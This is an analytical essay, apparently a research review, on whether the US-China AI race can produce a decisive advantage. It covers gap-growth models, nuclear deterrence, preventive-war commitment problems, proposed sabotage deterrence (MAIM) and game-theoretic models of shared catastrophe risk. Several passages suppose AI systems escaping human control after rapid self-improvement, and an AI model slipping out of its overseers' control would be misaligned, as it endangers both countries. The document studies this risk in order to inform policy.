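*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models when a technological lead grows and when it fades. The technology gap, G, is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. In the simplest case, G changes at a rate of λG per year. If λ is −0.15, imitation closes half the gap every 4.6 years. If λ is 0.1 because better AI speeds up AI research, the gap doubles every 6.9 years. Whether a lead is permanent therefore depends on the sign of λ, and the size of the original lead affects only how soon the gap becomes extreme.

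A lead can also grow when λ is negative. Suppose wider use of AI improves the technology at a rate β, and better technology widens its use at a rate ρ. If chips are plentiful, the lead grows when βρ exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close by themselves. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and each gap would close at a rate of 0.2, so the lead grows because 0.81 exceeds 0.04. When chips are scarce, a richer leader can get a similar effect by spending its extra income on more chips.

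Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with a wide range of assumptions. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those cases involved self-improving AI. In about a fifth of all runs, the two economies converged.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, which guaranteed that it would be positive in about five-eighths of the runs. The top of that range assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra research speed survives imitation by the follower. The results depend heavily on that fraction, which Sytsma chose for simplicity. The model also assumes that people keep control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast self-improvement would make keeping control less likely, and a government that had lost control of its AI would not have a decisive advantage.

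The simulations are more informative about how long a follower can wait. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. A strong response prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent with it.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even a country 100 times richer than its rival could not safely invade if the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined this obstacle in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs*. They told 80,000 Hours that a state could overcome it in three ways: by destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defenses that stop the surviving missiles.

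All three are very hard. Submarines are quiet, the ocean is vast and noisy, and seawater blocks radar. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. No attacker could rehearse the whole operation against the real target, and the rival would meanwhile be adding decoys and moving its launchers.

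Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks an AI leader could be able to carry out a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. In his account, such a strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware about tenfold, making it affordable to put tens of thousands of missile interceptors into orbit, along with large numbers of radar satellites that detect submarine wakes. The follower could build more missiles, but the leader could counter each one for less than the follower spent on it.

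Pimpale's own figures don't quite support his conclusion. In his example, the price of an interceptor that can stop a $1 million missile falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. At the two rocket companies he examines, production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending, so if AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects savings in production too, and larger ones in defense, but his argument holds only if nearly all of them occur. The follower's costs must also stay high, which is unlikely if it has similar AI a few months later.

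Fearon is more confident that deterrence would survive. His chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that a threatened state has many cheap countermeasures that require no advanced AI. It could disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, randomize its attack routes, or hide small nuclear devices inside the rival's territory. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion by any great power very unlikely. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The richer country doesn't automatically win, because the other side may care more about the outcome.

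If Fearon is right, winning the AI race would be worth much less than world domination. The leader could prosper, prevail in smaller disputes and perhaps seize some disputed territory, but it could not overthrow the loser's government. In the breakout condition from the previous section, W would be lower and the value of losing higher, and both changes favor restraint.

Deterrence could still weaken without failing completely. Winter-Levy described a long-running dispute over whether destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal would help at all. Most academic specialists think it would not, because the remaining 10 percent would be devastating. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who held that view might consider a lead decisive when most scholars did not.

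### Would a lead last long enough to use?

For Winter-Levy, the crucial question is whether AI gives the leader new military advantages faster than the follower can adapt. If it does, the follower becomes vulnerable for a time. He cited the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. He also warned that a rival might not notice if the leader used AI to analyze intelligence it already collects. Thousands of new satellites would be much easier to notice.

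But armed forces adopt technology slowly. Graylin writes that American security accreditation for an AI model can take more than a year, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design depends on factories, training and thousands of small decisions. If the follower is only a few months behind, it may have similar AI before the leader's forces have put theirs to use.

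Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because they need few new factories. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Graylin notes that OpenAI soon had a publicly available model that performed about as well on new benchmarks, and concludes that such advantages are very short-lived. Both companies are American, so this is better evidence about competition between laboratories than about how quickly China could follow.

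A follower can also steal a model it can't yet build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects against a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. But the follower would still need chips to run the stolen model. If the value of an advanced model came from running millions of copies, the country with more computing power would keep much of its advantage after the theft.

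Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, then lower the 4 to 3 to reflect these doubts. A government certain that its rival would hold back would then be indifferent between racing and restraint, so racing is no longer always the better choice. But the reduction is a judgment rather than an estimate, and a slightly more optimistic view of victory would restore the dilemma.

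### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best models between a few months and nine months behind the best US models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading models. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. Graylin estimates only two to three months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs.

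Other measures show a narrowing gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. These percentages can't be converted into a lead in months, and differences between scores tend to shrink as models approach the top of a test. CAISI compares only publicly released models, so its results leave out any advanced system that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

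China's position also doesn't depend on one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. The failure of any one Chinese lab would therefore do little to make an American lead permanent. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese labs to follow closely even if an American lab builds superintelligence first. He doubts that the advantage would be decisive unless it took effect immediately.

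The value of a six-month lead depends on how much the leader can achieve in that time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that the gap in capabilities matters and that there is no threshold at which being a week ahead brings supremacy. Sytsma uses a 2025 estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automating AI research might make these improvements three to six times faster. The table shows how much more computing power a follower would need to make up for its older software.

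| Follower's lag | No speed-up | Research 4 times faster | Research 6 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 8 months | 2.5 times | 40 times | 256 times |

A short lag is therefore reassuring only while research proceeds at roughly its ordinary pace. If research moved six times faster, a follower three months behind would be at a greater disadvantage than one eight months behind at the ordinary pace. Pimpale notes that by June 2026 OpenAI had used AI to make discoveries in mathematics and physics. This makes a large speed-up in AI research more plausible, but a speed-up that soon reached both countries would not by itself make the leader's advantage permanent.

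### What Washington believes

The idea of a winnable race entered American policy over several years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defense and technology circles. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT was released a month later, some senior officials grew more concerned that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it.

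Companies had reasons to encourage this view, since they used competition with China to argue for government contracts and against regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Transformer's article criticizes the race story but accepts that some advocates are sincere. It is better evidence of what officials heard than of what they privately concluded.

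The Trump administration also talks about winning, but not always in the same sense. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the administration's 2025 action plan as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. A country can lose market share and win it back, so a government that wants to win in Sacks's sense expects to compete with its rival again. Trump's slogans don't make clear which kind of victory he means.

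### What Beijing believes

Chinese policy treats AI mainly as a technology for the whole economy. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed national strategy, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project. This is stronger evidence, because a serious state effort to build human-level AI would probably require such a project, and it would be harder to conceal than an intention.

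Chinese experts disagree about human-level AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Some prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. A government that accepted the scientists' view would have less reason to expect a sudden victory through larger language models alone.

None of this proves that Beijing dismisses the danger of losing. Volz and Metz write that both countries see the race as decisive for gaining the upper hand militarily, technologically and economically. An upper hand is less than permanent domination, but Chinese leaders could fear permanent American domination even if they have no wish to dominate others permanently. IAPS leaves open whether they would expect American superintelligence to end China's status as a great power.

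### When the belief is false

Karl Mueller argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than its real effects do. Suppose a breakout has a 2 percent chance of success, but both governments believe the chance is 20 percent, above the 13 percent limit in the previous section's example. Both would attempt it, and they would almost certainly end up in an open race that was worse for both than holding back.

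If 20 percent were the true figure, accurate information would not help, and the two governments would have to make a breakout less likely to succeed, for instance by protecting their nuclear forces. If the figure is wrong, evidence could restore restraint, but each government would also have to believe that the other had accepted the evidence, because a Chinese leader who agreed with Fearon might still fear an American president who agreed with Aschenbrenner.

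Conversely, a lead might be decisive without anyone realizing it, and restraint could then last until the leader discovered what it could do. Winter-Levy's example of better intelligence analysis fits this case, since the follower might see no change.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, considers the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI more dangerous than its arrival, because each side has to guess what the other can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer, since both sides would have better information sooner. That would help if they learned that neither could win, but learning that a few months' lead was enough to win would remove their last doubts about racing for it.

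## Can valuing the future make conflict likelier?

Patience supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because cheating brings a gain now and losses later. In a fight for lasting power, the losses come first and the gains come later, so a state that cares more about the future may be more willing to fight.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modeled rivals who compete over several periods and found that they wasted more on conflict the more they valued the future. They also wasted more when they started with more resources, when those resources could grow faster, and when fighting was more effective. The rivals in this model had no way to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, allowed a peaceful division and found that war could still break out, even when neither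 side misjudged the other. Rivals who settle divide what is available today but give up the chance to gain a permanent advantage.

### A war that pays later

Suppose two equal states share an income of 100 in each of two periods. As long as both can fight, each spends 20 per period on arms, because neither dares to disarm alone. If they divide the income peacefully, each keeps 30 per period.

A war in the first period destroys 30 of the 100. Each state has an even chance of winning the remaining 70, which is worth 35 on average, or 15 after arms spending. The loser can't fight again, so in the second period the winner gets the full 100 and needs no arms. Before the war, that is worth 50 on average to each state. War is therefore worth 15 + 50δ to each state, compared with 30 + 30δ for peace.

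| δ | Peace | War in the first period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 60 |

Both states prefer war if δ is above 0.75. If the second period repeated forever, they would prefer war to an armed peace at any δ above about 0.43. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter them, because the loser of the war can't retaliate.

War is attractive in this example because an armed peace is expensive. If neither side needed arms, peace would be worth 50 + 50δ and war only 35 + 50δ, so war would never be the better choice. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a similar result for very patient states. Even if attacking first brings no advantage, at least one of them prefers war when it would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two spend on deterring each other.

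Powell's example is a letter President Eisenhower wrote to Dulles in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the country to war or into a form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. The United States went on paying for deterrence instead. Restraint on AI would have the same weakness if it required expensive monitoring indefinitely.

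Valuing the future can also make an AI breakout more attractive, because a breakout would probably require a large effort before it brought any benefit. If victory lasted forever and the attempt required no extra sacrifice, patience would make no difference to the choice. Take the earlier case in which restraint is worth 3 points per round, open racing 1 and permanent victory 15, and suppose a breakout has a 20 percent chance of success. On average, it then yields 0.8 points per round more than restraint, forever. If it requires an initial sacrifice of 10 points, a government with a δ of 0.9 would hold back because it values the total gain at only 8 points, while one with a δ of 0.95 would go ahead because it values the gain at 16.

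### The promise a rising power can't keep

A state can also have reason to fight because its rival is getting stronger. Political scientists call a war fought for this reason a preventive war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise would not hold once the rising state was dominant. Powell calls this a commitment problem, building on a model Fearon published in 1995.

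Suppose two states divide 100 points each round, and a war would permanently reduce that total to 80. One state is in decline, with a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 percent chance from the next round on.

- If it fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of getting 80 points per round, which averages 56.
- If it waits, the rising state will soon be the one that can expect 56 per round from a war. The declining state will have to concede at least that much, leaving itself at most 44.
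- The rising state can offer all 100 points in the first round to make up for this, but it can't offer more.

Peace is therefore worth at most 100(1 − δ) + 44δ per round to the declining state. At δ = 0.5 this is 72, more than the 56 it expects from war. At δ = 0.9 it is 49.6, less than war. The declining state attacks if δ is above about 0.79.

Both states would do better if the declining one kept 60 points in every round. The rising state would get 40, compared with the 24 it could expect from a war today. But once it had grown stronger, it could demand 56, and nobody could hold it to the original deal.

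Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power explain two other kinds of war. When attacking first brings a big advantage, a state that bargains gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. States may also bargain over a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights, so each concession leads to further demands. In all three cases, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, very patient states fight when the shift changes the chance of victory by more than 25 percentage points.

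Small concessions need not lead to war, even if they add up. A rising state can take a little at a time, keeping each demand just small enough that its rival accepts it rather than fights. A concession that suddenly shifts the balance of power, such as giving up a mountain pass, is more dangerous. By the same logic, a steady flow of AI chips to a rival would be less dangerous than a single transfer that let it automate its AI research.

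### Tingley's experiment

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) used a laboratory game to test whether a longer future makes preventive war more likely. He recruited 72 students and assigned half to games with a 0.3 chance of another round (δ) and half to games with a 0.7 chance. All the students knew the chance in their game.

In each pair, the rising player offered the declining player a share of $1. If the declining player accepted, they split the dollar that way and bargained again if there was another round. A rejection started a "war" in which each player lost 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent in later rounds.

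With these payoffs, the theory predicts that the declining player will reject every first-round offer if δ is above 0.5. At δ = 0.3, it predicts that the rising player will offer 73 cents and the declining player will accept. In each session of 12 students, every student played every other student twice.

| First-round offers | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
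| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, second time through | 35% | 61% |

Experienced players fought more often when the future was longer (δ = 0.7). Across all offers, the difference was only suggestive (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test), partly because players rejected nearly all offers below 50 cents at either δ. Among generous offers, the difference was large and statistically clear. Players offered more on average when δ was 0.7, so stingier offers can't explain the extra fighting.

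The exact predictions were much less accurate. At δ = 0.3, experienced players offered an average of 63 cents instead of the predicted 73, and over a third of the generous offers led to war, although the theory predicted that none would. At δ = 0.7, players accepted 39 percent of the generous offers instead of the predicted zero.

Another possible explanation is that war cost less relative to the prize when δ was 0.7. The loss was 20 cents in both treatments, but the winner could expect more rounds of income with the higher δ. In theory, a lower relative cost isn't enough to cause a war unless power is also shifting, but Tingley had no treatment with constant power to check whether people behaved that way.

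Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 game with a game theory class, testing some students before a lecture on repeated games and some after it. Students tested after the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. The lecture covered conditional punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, which might have taught them to cooperate more.

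### Can the stronger side reassure the weaker?

If AI is about to make the United States much stronger, China is the declining player. Chinese leaders might consider attacking before the shift, even if they would rather live with a powerful but harmless America. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how Washington could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. The United States would keep building powerful AI and limit only how it used it, whatever its rivals did, which makes this different from tacit restraint.

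They identify two obstacles to a binding American commitment. The power-shift problem is that the commitment has to bind a future United States that is far stronger than today's. A financial penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and other governments might no longer be able to punish a broken promise. The type-shift problem is that American intentions may change. A new president may be more aggressive, or the same officials may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

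Patell and Guest model a rival that must decide whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage. If attacking costs the rival c, and losing its sovereignty would cost it V, it holds off only if the chance p that the United States turns aggressive satisfies

p ≤ c/V.

If losing its sovereignty is five times as bad as a preventive war, the rival attacks once it puts that chance above 20 percent.

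Washington couldn't prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice up front, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would make the same sacrifice. Only a penalty that depends on later conduct can help, and it must be at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance. A penalty that large would work even if American intentions changed, so the limit on p matters only when the penalty is smaller.

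One way to create such a penalty would be to house many American AI chips in a country that Washington doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. It is unclear whether any government would agree to this, or whether losing the chips would matter enough to a country with a decisive lead. Patell and Guest also suggest more ordinary measures, such as training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more say over first strikes. They don't think any of these would be enough alone, and a rival would have trouble verifying that the AI systems behaved as promised.

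They conclude that reassurance is very hard if rivals are sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them, but easier if rivals are unsure. Their formal models cover only cases where the advantage is certain to arrive. Applying the same 20 percent limit to uncertain cases shows how much difference doubt could make.

| Chance that the United States gains a decisive lead | Highest tolerable chance that it would then use it to attack |
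| --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | Any |

A government needs only a little reassurance if it thinks a decisive lead is unlikely. It also needs less reassurance if it expects to catch up, because the American commitment then has to last only until it catches up.

But doubt may not keep the peace for long, because it may not last. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain about Hitler, not because it was confused about what he wanted. Similarly, Chinese leaders might tolerate an American lead only until they learned how powerful it was. Some measures meant to reassure them could even hasten that moment. Patell and Guest warn, for example, that new rules for weapons designed by AI might lead observers to think such weapons were close.

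### Sabotage before the win

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose punishing a bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, while rivals can still act. A state that saw a rival making such a bid would disable the project. It could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers only as a last resort. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They hope the threat alone would deter states from starting such a project, so that no attack would be needed.

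The threat works by lowering the chance that a breakout succeeds. In the earlier example where winning is worth 100, a government holds back if that chance is no higher than 13 percent. If its breakout would succeed 40 percent of the time without interference, its rival needs about a 67 percent chance of finding and stopping it to deter the attempt.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro analyzed a similar threat in an article that Political Violence at a Glance discusses. They argued that the most dangerous shifts in power usually come from a decision to build something, such as nuclear weapons. The threat of attack deters this work and keeps the peace if rivals can see it. Otherwise, they may attack on suspicion, possibly hitting a country that was building nothing.

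Detection is therefore the first difficulty for MAIM. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 67 percent of those bids but also 5 percent of ordinary projects. About six in ten alarms would then be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly damage ordinary projects.

The proposal's supporters answer that states should make their AI infrastructure more transparent, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists among the requirements for a stable regime. Transparency would help with large data centers, but much less with a secret improvement in research methods. It also requires rivals to reveal their most valuable targets to the states threatening to sabotage them.

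A second objection is that it is unclear which projects should count as a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence depends on events that are hard to mistake, such as a missile launch, but AI improves gradually. The clearest threshold is fully automated self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. But AI systems already help develop their successors, and laboratories can automate the remaining work one task at a time, so even this threshold is blurred. A rival that waits until it has clearly been crossed may have little time left to act, while a rival that acts earlier will attack projects that might never have crossed it.

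Reducing the attacker's losses from sabotage doesn't remove this problem. A cyberattack that does the attacker little harm is a more believable threat than a war, but it also takes less suspicion to justify. If the rival would lose 100 by losing its sovereignty and 20 by attacking, then under Patell and Guest's condition it attacks when it puts the danger above 20 percent. If it would lose only 2 by launching a cyberattack, the threshold falls to 2 percent, and few governments could persuade a rival that the danger was lower than that.

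Critics also fear that the victim of a cyberattack might retaliate and that an attack on a data center could lead to a war between nuclear powers. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety calls for clear escalation protocols and for building data centers away from cities. These measures could limit the harm from a strike, but a government might still regard the loss of its leading AI project as a reason for war.

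Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so it is better to agree on measures that make the threat more stable. Their argument is strongest if leaders already expect the AI race to have a decisive winner. If leaders don't expect this, openly preparing for sabotage could help convince them of it.

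Hendrycks and Khoja also say that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores that states could deliberately build such trust. Their analysis shows how hard that would be when a decisive lead is certain. The disagreement therefore matters most when such a lead is uncertain, because a modest commitment might then be enough and a threat of sabotage might do more harm than good.

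Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, see a benefit in mutual deterrence because it would slow both sides down, but they doubt it would stay stable. AI companies have good reasons to improve their security, and AI may help them do so. If the leading projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, a rival that wanted to stop one could threaten little besides a missile strike.

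## When does shared catastrophe risk make restraint pay?

A hurried race could produce an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten the country that built it as well as its rival. If both governments fear that enough, each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does, which would make the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Root (2026) is less confident. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeating the game makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation looks possible once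 the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a disaster would harm both sides equally, making it more severe does not slow the race. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the rival will do.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can build AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams.

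If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each of n teams chooses

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose s = 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. With five teams the chance rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

Information can also raise the chance of disaster. If the two hostile teams know their own capability, or everyone's, the chance is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent if they know neither. A team takes more risks when it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close.

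Fear of disaster already restrains the race in this model. Only the relative values of winning, losing and disaster matter, so a low e can mean either that the teams like each other or that a disaster would be far worse than losing. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −9, then e is 0.1, and two teams with μ = 1 and no information take every precaution. If losing is as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the same teams take fewer precautions.

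### A race that neither side should want

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions usually used to justify racing also make it extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A rival that expected to end up at another country's mercy might attack that country's data centers before it could build superintelligence. Losing control of an AI that could defeat great powers would be catastrophic, and such an AI would probably have improved too quickly for control methods to keep up. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

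Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument requires this order.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do so. They therefore expect that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

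Another of their examples is less encouraging. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build, because building gives it a 90 percent chance of avoiding both and holding back gives it only 80 percent. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. If building carried a 50 percent risk of losing control, it would need to be only 50 percent sure.

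Both examples are stag hunts, so we can't judge from that label alone whether restraint is realistic. That depends more on how much danger leaders see in racing, and a president who expected to control the AI might not count concentrated power as a danger.

### Weighing disaster against the lead

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be to change the game. Two equal countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability x, below one half, of reaching AGI first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the expected loss from a catastrophe.

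The example below uses A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

At c = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and at c = 3 it is a stag hunt. The game changes when c passes the value of the better odds that a country gains by accelerating:

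c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Here the right-hand side is 2. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is a race. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is the better choice when

p ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

At c = 3, the country has to be 67 percent confident that its rival will hold back before restraint is worthwhile, but at c = 10 it needs to be only 20 percent confident. A worse disaster therefore makes the case for restraint much stronger, provided the rival might hold back. If the rival is certain to accelerate, c makes no difference, because the country suffers that loss whatever it does.

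Abraham and colleagues also assume that countries gain nothing from reaching AGI sooner if both accelerate. If they did gain, both might prefer racing over mutual restraint, which would make the game a deadlock. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han has this structure in each round. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safe development can expect 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development, they can expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of a setback, so both do better by racing unless that risk exceeds about 13 percent.

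### The race over time

In RAND's repeated version, the "temporal race", AGI arrives in each round with probability h and ends the game. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect ordinary returns from their existing AI and choose again.

Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Let g be (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from better odds. Let u be the ordinary return per round when both hold back, and v the return from accelerating alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

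h(g − c) < (1 − h)(u − v).

Restraint can be the better choice even when c is below g if holding back yields more before AGI arrives, and a more distant AGI makes that more likely. But a country that accelerates may well gain more in the meantime, and then a longer wait for AGI makes restraint less attractive. With g = 2, h = 10 percent and an extra 0.5 per round from accelerating, c has to exceed 6.5 instead of 2 for restraint to be the better choice.

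Restraint is much easier when the countries can respond to each other. Let w be the ordinary return per round when both accelerate. Under grim trigger, the condition becomes

c + [(1 − h)/h](u − w) > hg + (1 − h)(v − w).

If u equals w and the other numbers stay the same, c only has to exceed 0.65. Cheating improves a country's odds for a single round, in which AGI probably won't arrive, but it starts a race in which both countries will incur c when AGI does arrive.

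This result assumes that the rival detects the acceleration and matches it after one round. It also assumes that the cheater keeps no head start, so the two countries have equal odds again once both accelerate. If the head start lasted, the breakout condition would apply again.

### Four possible outcomes

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. W is the winner's advantage, and it equals 1 if the winner takes everything.

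A state that pauses can still win, and somebody wins even if both pause, so the "moratorium" is closer to a slower, perfectly safe race than to a ban.

If two states are equal, W = 1, and luck plays a fairly small part in who wins, a state that races has an 82 percent chance of beating a rival that pauses.

| Rival's choice | Own choice | Chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
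| Pauses | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Pauses | Race | 69% | 12% |
| Races | Pause | 18% | 12% |
| Races | Race | 42% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice once C exceeds about 1.6, meaning a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, C has to exceed about 8.9, because pausing then gives up a large chance of winning but lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than 3 percentage points.

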